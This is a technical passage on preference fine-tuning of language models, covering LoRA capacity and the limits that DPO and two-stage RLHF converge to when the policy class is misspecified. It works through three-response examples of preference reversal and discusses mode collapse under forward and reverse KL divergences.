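Developers often narrow the model class to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction to it, so that the layer uses $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, so the correction depends on at most $r$ directions in the layer's input. Others freeze entire layers, as Shi and colleagues did to create a weak policy.

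An adapter's rank can affect how well supervised fine-tuning works. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises experiments by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, where adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. Capturing 90% of the variance in the changes made by full fine-tuning required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

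*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that when Gemma-2-9B was trained on 10,000 instruction examples, the final training loss fell steadily with rank, from 1.127 at rank 4 to 0.991 at rank 32. But this comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the larger adapters may simply have learned faster. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that dividing the correction by the rank $r$ makes early learning equally fast at every rank. The Gemma experiment instead multiplied the correction by the same constant at every rank, so by that argument the first updates were about eight times as large at rank 32 as at rank 4.

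Thinking Machines, an AI company, avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, but their loss kept falling more slowly. Projection error should eventually appear as a floor under the loss. The company found no clear floor, but its main runs made only one pass through the data and could have ended before reaching one.

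Reinforcement learning seems to need much less capacity. On mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as full fine-tuning. It attributes this to each attempted answer supplying only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters.

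Evidence on human preferences is more limited but consistent with this. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study of LLaMA-7B in which RLHF with adapters matched or slightly outperformed RLHF with full fine-tuning. The bit count also applies here, since 100,000 preference labels contain at most 100,000 bits.

This argument concerns how much a model can learn from the data, so it has little bearing on what happens as the data grows without limit. An adapter may have enough capacity to store all the information in 100,000 labels and still be unable to express the target policy. Even when an adapter matches full fine-tuning, both may be equally far from the target.

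*Structure Over Scale* reports that, in reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm, raising an adapter's rank past a threshold made policies fail suddenly and irrecoverably. The failure must come from optimisation rather than the model class, because a higher-rank adapter can express every correction that a lower-rank one can.

### When the network can fit every training pair

The best reason to doubt that misspecification matters in practice is that these networks are large compared with their preference data. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 comparisons has 80,000 parameters per comparison. Such a network can usually fit every pair, in which case the training loss gives no sign that the model class is wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore expect the projection error to be small.

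The objection holds for the training pairs. It also weakens the case for blaming misspecification when a model misjudges new responses. By the counting argument alone, a model would run short of parameters only after billions of comparisons that each add different information. With 100,000 comparisons, many errors on new responses will be estimation errors, which more data would reduce.

Even when the policy fits the training pairs, its shared weights also determine its behaviour on every other response. As comparisons accumulate, those weights must satisfy more demands at once. The output layer still has $D$ directions, and the policy must still encode $q^*$ after every possible beginning of a response. A more modest goal is to find the best policy in a class that may not contain an optimal one, which *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) calls agnostic policy learning.

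### The policies that training can reach

A training run also explores only part of the full class, because it starts at the reference policy and takes a limited number of small steps. If each step moves the parameters by at most $\eta$, then after $T$ steps they are at most $\eta T$ from where they started.

We can see the effect by giving the three-response model a second parameter, φ, so that the logits of A, B and C are θ + 0.01φ, −θ + 0.01φ and 0. This model can express the β = 1 target exactly, with θ = −0.5 and φ = 150. But φ affects the logits so weakly that, for comparable errors, plain gradient descent changes 0.01φ about ten thousand times more slowly than θ. If training stops once θ has settled, φ is still near zero and the policy is nearly the same as the one-number model's. An optimiser that moved both parameters at equal speed would still need 300 times as many steps for φ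 as for θ.

By the earlier definitions, this is optimisation error, because the class contains the target. In practice it behaves much like projection error, in that more comparisons won't remove it, though longer training will. The set of policies that training can effectively reach therefore matters more than the set that the architecture could express with ideal weights.

Like early stopping, the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but it also changes the target. For large β, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the available implicit rewards by a flat surface through the reference policy, spanned by the gradients of its log-probabilities. In the one-number model, the true rewards lie off this surface at any β. Raising β from 1 to 10 shrinks all the differences between responses but doesn't correct their order. At β = 10, the target still makes A more likely than C, but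 the maximum-likelihood projection gives A 31.6% and C 33.3%.

How far training moves a model from the reference policy also depends on the method. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. This fits the success of rank-1 adapters, but there are two possible explanations. The target policies may lie close to the reference, so that a small class is enough, or training may stay close to the reference whatever the rank and leave the extra capacity unused. Comparing adapters with full fine-tuning can't distinguish these explanations, because both methods start from the same policy and optimize the same objective.

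## What DPO converges to

When a network cannot express the target policy, some setting of its parameters still gives the lowest expected DPO loss. Gopalan and colleagues identify the resulting policy using implicit rewards instead of probabilities. Every policy in the class has an implicit reward function, and DPO selects the policy whose reward function predicts preferences closest to the true ones. Closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data, so two developers with the same model and the same raters can end up with different policies if they ask about different pairs.

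### The weighted projection

Let $w(x,y,y')$ be the weight of a pair. Raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p^* = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)$, and a policy with implicit reward $r_\theta$ predicts the probability $p_\theta = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big)$. With unlimited data, a fraction $p^*$ of the labels on each pair favour $y$, so the DPO loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x,y,y'} w\,\big[\,p^*\log p_\theta + (1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta)\,\big].$$

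Write $d(p\,\|\,q)$ for the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Adding and subtracting the entropy $H(p^*) = -p^*\log p^* - (1-p^*)\log(1-p^*)$ splits the loss into two sums:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x,y,y'} w\,d(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) + \sum_{x,y,y'} w\,H(p^*).$$

The second sum comes from disagreement among the raters and does not contain θ, so minimising the loss means minimising the first sum. This proves the theorem that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards. The distance is the KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often raters compare each pair.

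This is the general result on maximum likelihood, with a pair of responses as the input and the rater's label as the output. The pair weights act as the input distribution, so they affect the limit when no policy in the class has an implicit reward that matches every difference in true reward. Gopalan and colleagues call this limit a reverse-KL projection, although the true distribution is the first argument, as in the forward KL.

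Because the divergence compares probabilities, DPO is much more sensitive to errors in the reward difference between two responses when that difference is small. Treating two responses as equal when their rewards differ by 1 adds 0.111 to the divergence per comparison. Estimating a difference of 10 as 5 adds only 0.006, since raters would almost always choose the better response at either value.

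### Implicit rewards near the reference policy

The surface that a network's implicit rewards form is generally curved, but near the reference policy a first-order expansion gives

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \approx \beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the reference policy. Each parameter contributes one fixed pattern, which records how fast the log-probability of every response changes as that parameter increases. In this approximation, the expressible rewards are the weighted sums of these patterns, known as their span. The flat surface is the same for every β, because a larger β only means that a smaller parameter change produces the same reward.

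In their ICLR 2026 slides, Gopalan and colleagues picture a large β as stretching the curved surface until it looks flat around the reference policy. Doubling β halves the parameter change needed to produce a given reward. The leading term omitted from the expansion is proportional to β times the square of that change, so it also halves. They prove that a sufficiently large β makes the error arbitrarily small.

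Developers often use a small β, for which this guarantee is of little use. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, expressing a reward difference of 1 requires changing the odds between two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This moves the policy far from the reference, where the network's gradients may be very different from its initial gradients. The weighted-projection theorem holds for any β because it does not use the expansion.

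For one family of policies the flat picture is exact where it matters. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study softmax policies and include the linear case, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi(x,y)$. The normalising constant cancels from the difference between two responses:

$$r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y') = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big).$$

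The DPO loss depends only on such differences. The three-response model belongs to this family, so the calculation below holds for every β, although Gopalan and colleagues state their result for large β.

### The three-response example

As before, the model chooses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta = 0$. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. At $\theta = 0$, the gradients of the three log-probabilities are 1, −1 and 0, so up to a shared constant the implicit rewards are $a$, $-a$ and 0, where $a = \beta\theta$.

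Only the number $a$ can vary, and each pair of responses calls for a different value.

| Difference | True reward | Implicit reward | a that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2a | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | a | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | −a | −2 |

To find the compromise, note that the derivative of $d\big(p\,\|\,\sigma(u)\big)$ with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-p$. The three implicit differences change with $a$ at rates of 2, 1 and −1, so the minimum satisfies

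$$2w_{AB}\big[\sigma(2a)-\sigma(-1)\big] + w_{AC}\big[\sigma(a)-\sigma(1)\big] + w_{BC}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-a)\big] = 0.$$

All three terms increase with $a$. If every pair has some weight, their sum is negative at $a = -2$ and positive at $a = 1$, so there is exactly one solution between those values. The next table gives this solution for several sets of weights, along with the resulting policy at β = 1.

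| Weights AB : AC : BC | a | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 |
| 1 : 3.65 : 1 | 0.00 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | +0.40 | 47.2% | 21.2% | 31.6% | 0.90 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | −0.49 | 18.9% | 50.3% | 30.8% | 1.19 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | −1.32 | 5.4% | 74.6% | 20.0% | 1.55 |

With equal weights, DPO makes B the most likely response and raises the expected reward from the reference policy's 1.00 to 1.17. When raters compare A with C ten times as often as each other pair, DPO makes A the most likely response and B the least likely, and the expected reward falls to 0.90. To fit the frequent A–C comparisons, DPO must raise A relative to C. It can do this only by raising θ, which also lowers B.

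To find the turning point, set $a = 0$ in the equation above. The left-hand side becomes $0.462\,w_{AB} - 0.231\,w_{AC} + 0.381\,w_{BC}$. If the other two weights are 1, this changes sign at $w_{AC} = 3.65$. At exactly that weight, DPO returns the reference policy even after unlimited training. Shi and colleagues constructed an earlier example in which DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, but theirs relied on a symmetric reward.

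The result is a preference reversal, in which the policy ranks two responses in the opposite order from the raters. The target policy can also reverse preferences, as Yang and colleagues point out, but here it ranks B, A and C correctly, so the reversal comes from the projection. B loses probability while the inferior A gains it, which is more severe than likelihood displacement, where the preferred and rejected responses can both lose probability.

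No choice of weights avoids a reversal. If $a$ is negative, the order is B, C, A, which reverses A and C. If $a$ is positive, the order is A, C, B, which reverses both pairs that include B. Equal weights produce the smaller of these two mistakes.

A developer who tracked ranking accuracy on the training data might not notice the problem. With weights of 1 : 10 : 1, the A–C pair makes up ten of every twelve comparisons. A policy with positive $a$ agrees with the majority of raters on that pair and is 83% accurate, while a policy with negative $a$ agrees with them only on the other two pairs and is 17% accurate, even though it makes the best response the most likely.

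The value of β does not affect $a$, but it does affect how far the policy moves, since θ = $a$/β. The expected reward is

$$1 + \frac{e^{-\theta}-1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1},$$

which is below 1 whenever θ is positive. With the 1 : 10 : 1 weights and β = 10, it is 0.99. With β = 0.1 it is 0.98, but the policy is very different: A has a probability of 98.2%, C 1.8% and B 0.03%. The target policy at that β gives B more than 99.99%. The loss in expected reward is small only because the policy has also nearly abandoned C.

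The fitted parameter also depends on the loss. With unlimited data and the same β = 1 target, fitting the same model by maximum likelihood to samples from the target gives θ = −0.68, whereas DPO with equal weights gives −0.43. The estimates differ because maximum likelihood matches the frequencies of responses while DPO matches preferences between them, and the model's single parameter cannot do both.

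When all the reward differences are small, σ is nearly a straight line and the projection reduces to weighted least squares on those differences. For this model, with $w_{AB}=w_{BC}=1$, least squares gives

$$a \approx \frac{w_{AC}-4}{w_{AC}+5}.$$

This formula gives −0.50 for equal weights and +0.40 for a weight of 10, both close to the exact answers. Its value changes sign at a weight of 4, which is also where the sign would change for a KL projection with its two arguments swapped.

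Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same kind of limit for Bradley-Terry reward models in a setting where the error comes from the labels. Xing assumes that raters notice the difference between responses more easily in some pairs than in others. The fitted scores can then rank a worse response above a better one, even if most raters choose correctly on every pair. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a single reward fits the labels perfectly, and the error comes from the policy class.

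### How extreme the weights have to be

The reversal between A and B needs a weight of 3.65 because B is much better than A. If A had a true reward of 1.9 instead of 1, a weight of 1.16 would be enough, but the reversal would matter little because the two rewards would differ by only 0.1. In this model, a mild imbalance can cause only mistakes that lose little reward.

Gopalan and colleagues assume that developers draw both responses from the reference policy. If that policy is uniform, all three pairs are equally common, so the 1 : 10 : 1 weights require either a different reference policy or some other way of choosing pairs.

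A different reference policy can easily produce them. Suppose the reference policy gives A and C 47.6% each and B only 4.8%, and training multiplies the probabilities of A, C and B by $e^{\theta}$, 1 and $e^{-\theta}$ before rescaling them to sum to one. Two independent draws then yield A and C ten times as often as either other pair. The loss depends only on implicit rewards, so $a$ is again 0.40. At β = 1, the probability of B, the best response, falls from 4.8% to 2.6% because B was rare to begin with and raters seldom saw it.

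In this case, however, the expected reward rises from 0.57 to 0.64, because A also gains probability at the expense of C. When pairs come from the reference policy, DPO seldom lowers the expected reward of this model. If A and C are equally common, $a$ becomes positive once each is more than 3.65 times as common as B. A small increase in θ lowers the expected reward only if each is less than 4 times as common as B. For small policy changes, DPO therefore lowers the expected reward only between those two ratios.

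That gap is an instance of a mismatch described in *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025). When developers sample both responses from the current policy, the gradient of the DPO loss does not align with the gradient of the true objective $J$. The DPO gradient contains differences between preference probabilities, $\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)$, whereas the gradient of $J$ contains differences between rewards, $\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta$. The logistic function compresses large reward differences, so the B–C comparisons get less weight than they should. *PILAF* proposes a sampling scheme that aligns the two gradients to first order.

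The fall from 1.00 to 0.90 therefore depends on a mismatch between the reference policy and the choice of pairs. Equal weights can also lower the expected reward if the reference policy is uneven. For example, if the reference policy is the member of the class with θ = 2, it gives A 86.7%, B 1.6% and C 11.7%. With equal weights, DPO still gives $a = -0.43$, so at β = 1 it lowers θ to 1.57. B rises to 3.4%, but C rises to 16.6%, and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

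Such mismatches can arise when developers reuse comparisons collected from another model or choose pairs deliberately. Han and colleagues describe the usual practice as generating a few responses per prompt from the reference policy and labelling either one pair or all pairs. Since labels cost far more than responses, they propose generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. Assuming the target is realizable, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far the resulting DPO policy falls short of the best value of $J$. The choice of pairs then affects only how quickly estimation error shrinks, but if the target is outside the class, it also changes the policy that DPO approaches.

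Their method can still work well in practice. In their DPO experiments on the IMDb and Anthropic-HH datasets, the chosen pairs consistently gave better results than common alternatives for the same number of labels. Those experiments used limited labelling budgets, for which lower estimation error may well outweigh a shift in the limit.

The model in the example also has only one parameter. A second parameter that raised or lowered C alone would let it match all three rewards, and the weights would no longer affect the result. In a large network, a similar conflict requires comparisons that push the same combination of parameters in opposite directions, with no other combination that could separate them. When a developer labels one pair per prompt, those comparisons will usually concern different prompts. The theorem shows how DPO would settle such a conflict, but not how often one occurs.

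### Why covering every response is not enough

One might suspect that DPO fails in the example because the data leave something out. Song, Swamy and colleagues study this kind of failure in *The Importance of Online Data*. They say that a reference policy has global coverage if, for some constant $C$, no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does.

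Without global coverage, DPO can provably fail without limit. In one example, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. A DPO policy slightly underestimates the rewards of those two, so their probabilities add up to less than one, and the remaining probability goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL penalty is infinite, even though the implicit reward is nearly right on the other two.

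The three-response example has no such gap. Its reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so it satisfies the condition with $C = 3$. Raters also compare every pair an unlimited number of times. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage does not ensure that DPO finds the best policy.

This is compatible with the result of Song and colleagues, who prove that with global coverage the shortfall in $J$ is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses drawn from the reference policy. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. They assume separately that the implicit reward is accurate, and misspecification can make that assumption impossible to satisfy.

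In the example, even the most accurate implicit reward in the class, at $a = -0.5$, has an error of ε = 0.5 after the best constant shift. Following the steps of their proof then gives a bound of 3 on the shortfall, although the rewards range only from 0 to 2. With the 1 : 10 : 1 weights, DPO produces an implicit reward with an error of 1.04. The reference policy's implicit reward is the same for all three responses and has an error of only 0.67, so by this measure training has made the implicit reward a less accurate model of the raters' preferences than it was at the start.

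## What two-stage RLHF converges to

Two-stage RLHF makes two projections. Fitting the reward model projects the raters' preferences onto the reward class, and reinforcement learning then projects a target policy onto the policy class. DPO makes only one projection, from the true reward onto the rewards that its policies can express.

### Two projections in sequence

The reward loss has the same form as the DPO loss, so with unlimited data the first stage is the same weighted projection, but onto reward models instead of implicit rewards. If the reward class does not contain the true reward, the pair weights determine which errors the reward model makes, and those errors carry over to the second stage. From here on, we assume that the reward model has learned $r^*$ exactly.

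What the next stage does follows from the identity that came with the definition of the target policy. For a single prompt it reads

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues, who published this identity in 2022. The identity holds for every policy, so it also holds within any restricted class, as Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With an accurate reward and perfect optimisation, RLHF therefore finds the best policy in the class as measured by $J$, which is the reverse-KL projection of the target. DPO has no such guarantee when the target lies outside the class.

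Gopalan and colleagues note that RLHF also cannot lower the average true reward. The reference policy is in the class and pays no penalty, so the best policy must have a $J$ at least as high as the reference policy's average reward. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}r^* \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}r^*+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is an average over the prompts used for reinforcement learning, so the reward can still fall on some of them. When the policy class is misspecified, the mix of prompts also affects the limit, as the input distribution does in maximum likelihood.

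### The solution near the reference policy

When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues solve for it approximately. Write $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ for the change in parameters. The expected reward is then roughly linear in Δ, and the KL penalty, which has its minimum at $\Delta = 0$, is roughly quadratic:

$$J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}r^* + g^\top\Delta-\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta,$$

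$$g=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}^\top\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}F^{+}g$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient of the expected reward and $F^{+}$ is the inverse of $F$, or its pseudo-inverse if $F$ is not invertible. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. Multiplying $g$ by $F^{+}$ gives the natural gradient, the direction that increases expected reward most for a given change in the policy rather than in the parameters.

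The same formula gives the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the true reward on the features $\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}$, where each response is weighted by its probability under the reference policy. DPO fits the reward with the same features, but it uses a logistic loss and weights each pair by how often raters compare it. The two fits coincide if reward differences are small and raters compare independent draws from the reference policy.

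In the three-response example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With a uniform reference policy, $g=(1-2+0)/3=-1/3$ and $F=(1+1+0)/3=2/3$, so $a=\beta\theta=-0.5$. This calculation does not use the pair weights, which can move DPO's solution anywhere between −2 and 1.

For smaller β the approximation fails, but this model is simple enough to solve exactly.

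| β | a | RLHF policy: A, B, C | Target policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.53 | 31.6%, 35.1%, 33.3% | 33.2%, 36.7%, 30.1% |
| 1 | −1.00 | 9.1%, 66.4%, 24.5% | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |
| 0.1 | −2.00 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

At β = 1, RLHF gives B almost exactly the right probability but still ranks C above A. Its expected reward is 1.42, compared with 1.17 for DPO with equal pair weights. At β = 0.1, the projection error almost disappears because the target puts nearly all the probability on B and the model can do the same.

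The solution does depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A and C 47.6% each and B 4.8%, as in an earlier variant, the natural-gradient formula gives $a=+0.40$. So when β is large, RLHF also makes the best response less likely, even though the expected reward rises.

With this reference policy and β = 0.1, the best policy in the class puts almost all its probability on B and has a $J$ of about 1.70. But at the reference policy, $J$ increases towards A, so gradient ascent from there ends with almost all the probability on A and a $J$ of about 0.93. This shortfall is an optimisation error, since the class contains a better policy, and it shows that an ordinary training run can miss the projection even with one parameter and an exact reward.

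### Rewards that lead to the same policy

Near the reference policy, the reward affects the solution only through $g$. Suppose we add a change $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big]=0.$$

If adding a vector δ to the rewards leaves $g$ unchanged, the policy stays the same too. Such a δ is in the null space of the linear map from rewards to $g$. Gopalan and colleagues prove that two rewards give the same local solution exactly when they differ by a vector in this null space. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt always leaves the solution unchanged. When there are fewer parameters than prompt-response pairs, many other changes to the rewards do too.

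In the three-response example, $g=(r_A-r_B)/3$, so the reward of C has no effect. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 lead to the same policy as rewards of 1, 2 and 10 if β is large enough. This happens because, near the reference policy, a small change in θ moves probability between A and B but barely changes the probability of C.

Rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 also belong to this equivalence class and are the implicit reward at $a=-0.5$. Gopalan and colleagues show that each equivalence class contains exactly one reward that the linearised policy class can express. This reward has the smallest average squared value under the reference policy of any reward in its equivalence class.

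This explains why the two methods respond so differently to the data. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model can learn the null-space part of the reward, but that part then has no effect on the policy stage. In DPO, it still influences the labels, and the policy must fit those labels with its own parameters, which is why frequent comparisons between A and C increased θ.

### What happens to a target with several modes

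The direction of the KL divergence matters far from the reference policy. Suppose a model writes emails with a greeting and a sign-off, each either formal or casual. Raters give a reward of 4 if both are formal, 3.5 if both are casual and 0 if they clash. The reference policy makes the four combinations equally likely, and β = 1. The target policy has two modes (separate groups of likely responses), one formal and one casual.

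Now suppose every policy in the model class chooses the greeting and the sign-off independently. Such a policy can't produce both kinds of consistent email without also producing clashing ones. The two projections handle this limitation in opposite ways.

| Policy | Both formal | Both casual | Clashing | Expected reward | KL(target ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60.9% | 36.9% | 2.2% | 3.73 | 0 | 0 |
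| Forward-KL projection | 38.4% | 14.5% | 47.1% | 2.04 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Reverse-KL projection | 95.8% | 0.04% | 4.1% | 3.84 | 2.19 | 0.46 |

The forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), heavily penalises a policy that almost never writes casual emails, so its projection is mode-covering, meaning that it includes both modes even though this produces many clashes. The reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), averages over the policy's own outputs, so it penalises clashes but adds no penalty for omitting casual emails, and its projection is mode-seeking.

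RLHF finds the reverse-KL projection, which has a higher expected reward than the target but almost never uses a style that raters liked nearly as much as the one it favours. The reverse KL also has a worse local minimum, where about 92% of emails are casual throughout, so which style the policy keeps can depend on the path of optimisation.

Dymetman shows a similar effect in a tiny language model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A response is valid if its first and last tokens match, but the policy can only look back one token when choosing the next. At β = 0.2, the optimised policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token three times. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one sequence. The reference policy restricted to valid responses puts about 49% on the six valid sequences that contain two different tokens.

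The policy in the class that minimizes forward KL to this restricted reference policy preserves far more variety, but only 39% of its responses are valid, compared with 35% for the reference policy. Dymetman treats the concentrated policy as the failure because the class contains policies much closer to the restricted reference. But the concentrated policy is better for a user who needs one valid answer.

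Such a collapse can also occur without misspecification. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so that the model class contained the target, the policy still collapsed under gradient ascent at small β.

### Whether DPO is a forward-KL projection

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) argues that RLHF is mode-seeking, while DPO minimises the forward KL and so covers modes. This appears to conflict with the theorem that DPO projects rewards using pairwise preferences.

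Their result concerns a version of DPO that uses $K$ responses per prompt instead of the usual two. They draw the responses from the reference policy and use a reward model to assign each a share proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. They then train the policy so that its probability ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rescaled to sum to one over the $K$ responses, match those shares. As $K$ goes to infinity, the gradient of the training loss becomes that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

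The pairwise theorem holds for two responses, with any pair weights and any policy class, given unlimited Bradley-Terry labels. Its forward KL is between the true and predicted preferences on each pair, not between distributions over whole responses. The forward-KL interpretation of DPO requires many responses per prompt, all drawn from the reference policy.

Ordinary DPO multiplies the policy's log-ratio by β instead of dividing the reward by β. In the large-$K$ limit, the comparison is then between the β = 1 target and a rescaled policy proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$. In the three-response example, this limit is $a=-0.68$ at every β. Ordinary DPO's solution varies with the pair weights and can be positive, while the forward-KL projection from the uniform reference policy is never positive.

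Ji and colleagues also propose efficient exact optimization (EXO), which reverses the divergence in their generalised loss. For large $K$, EXO's gradient points in the same direction as RLHF's, whatever the policy class. In their tests on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, EXO achieved a higher reward than DPO for the same divergence from the reference policy. Their generalised DPO did better with four responses than with two, but worse again with eight, which they attribute to the forward KL's tendency to spread probability.

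In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, both methods were trained directly on preference pairs. In 55% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the ones raters had chosen, compared with 30.5% for DPO. But this version of EXO also used two responses per prompt, so the large-$K$ theorem doesn't explain its advantage. And because the training runs were finite, the comparison could reflect how the two losses behave during optimisation more than where they converge.

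In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove more generally that RLHF with the true reward and DPO can have different solutions once the policy is constrained. Their constraints include limited capacity, early stopping and weight decay (which penalizes large parameters). They tested this on a three-response problem that the model could solve exactly, adding the same penalty on the policy to both objectives. The two solutions agreed without the penalty and moved further apart as the penalty grew.

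This matters for ordinary DPO because many datasets contain only one label per pair. If a flexible model fits every such label, it can keep lowering the DPO loss by increasing the implicit reward differences, and the unconstrained minimisers of the loss no longer depend on the reference policy. Developers rely on constraints such as early stopping to prevent this. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's practical success can't be credited only to its equivalence with RLHF, because the constraints it needs also break that equivalence.

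### Collapse that is already in the target

Models often produce less varied responses after reinforcement learning. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute this to the mode-seeking reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue instead that the target policy itself is often concentrated on one mode, so even a perfectly flexible policy would lose its variety.

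Their argument uses the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the target, which is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. When β is small, a small difference in reward therefore changes this ratio enormously. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. In the email example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces casual emails from 36.9% of the target to 0.7%, before any projection.

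If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy at every β. This is common when a program checks answers and gives every correct one a reward of 1. Lowering β then makes wrong answers rarer, but rare correct answers stay just as rare relative to other correct ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward and treats the KL penalty as opposing it.

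If the penalty is reversed from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to preserve variety, the target can still collapse, but more slowly. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversal creates a new target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, rather than a forward-KL projection onto the old target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under this new target, all responses except the best one together receive at most $\beta(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}}))/\Delta$, where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the next. In the email example with β = 0.1, the new target retains 4.7% casual emails instead of 0.7%.

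GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. Across many values of β and random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference policy already favoured. They then raised the rewards of good responses that the reference policy rarely produced, so that the target gave all good responses equal probability. With these rewards, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

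The new rewards show that changing the target can restore variety, but the shape of the original target doesn't fully explain the collapse. That target keeps the reference policy's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would produce a single answer only if the ratio were already extreme. It can't explain any run that settled on 2. Projection error is also an unlikely cause, because a network this size can express any split between two short answers. Optimisation probably caused some of the collapse.

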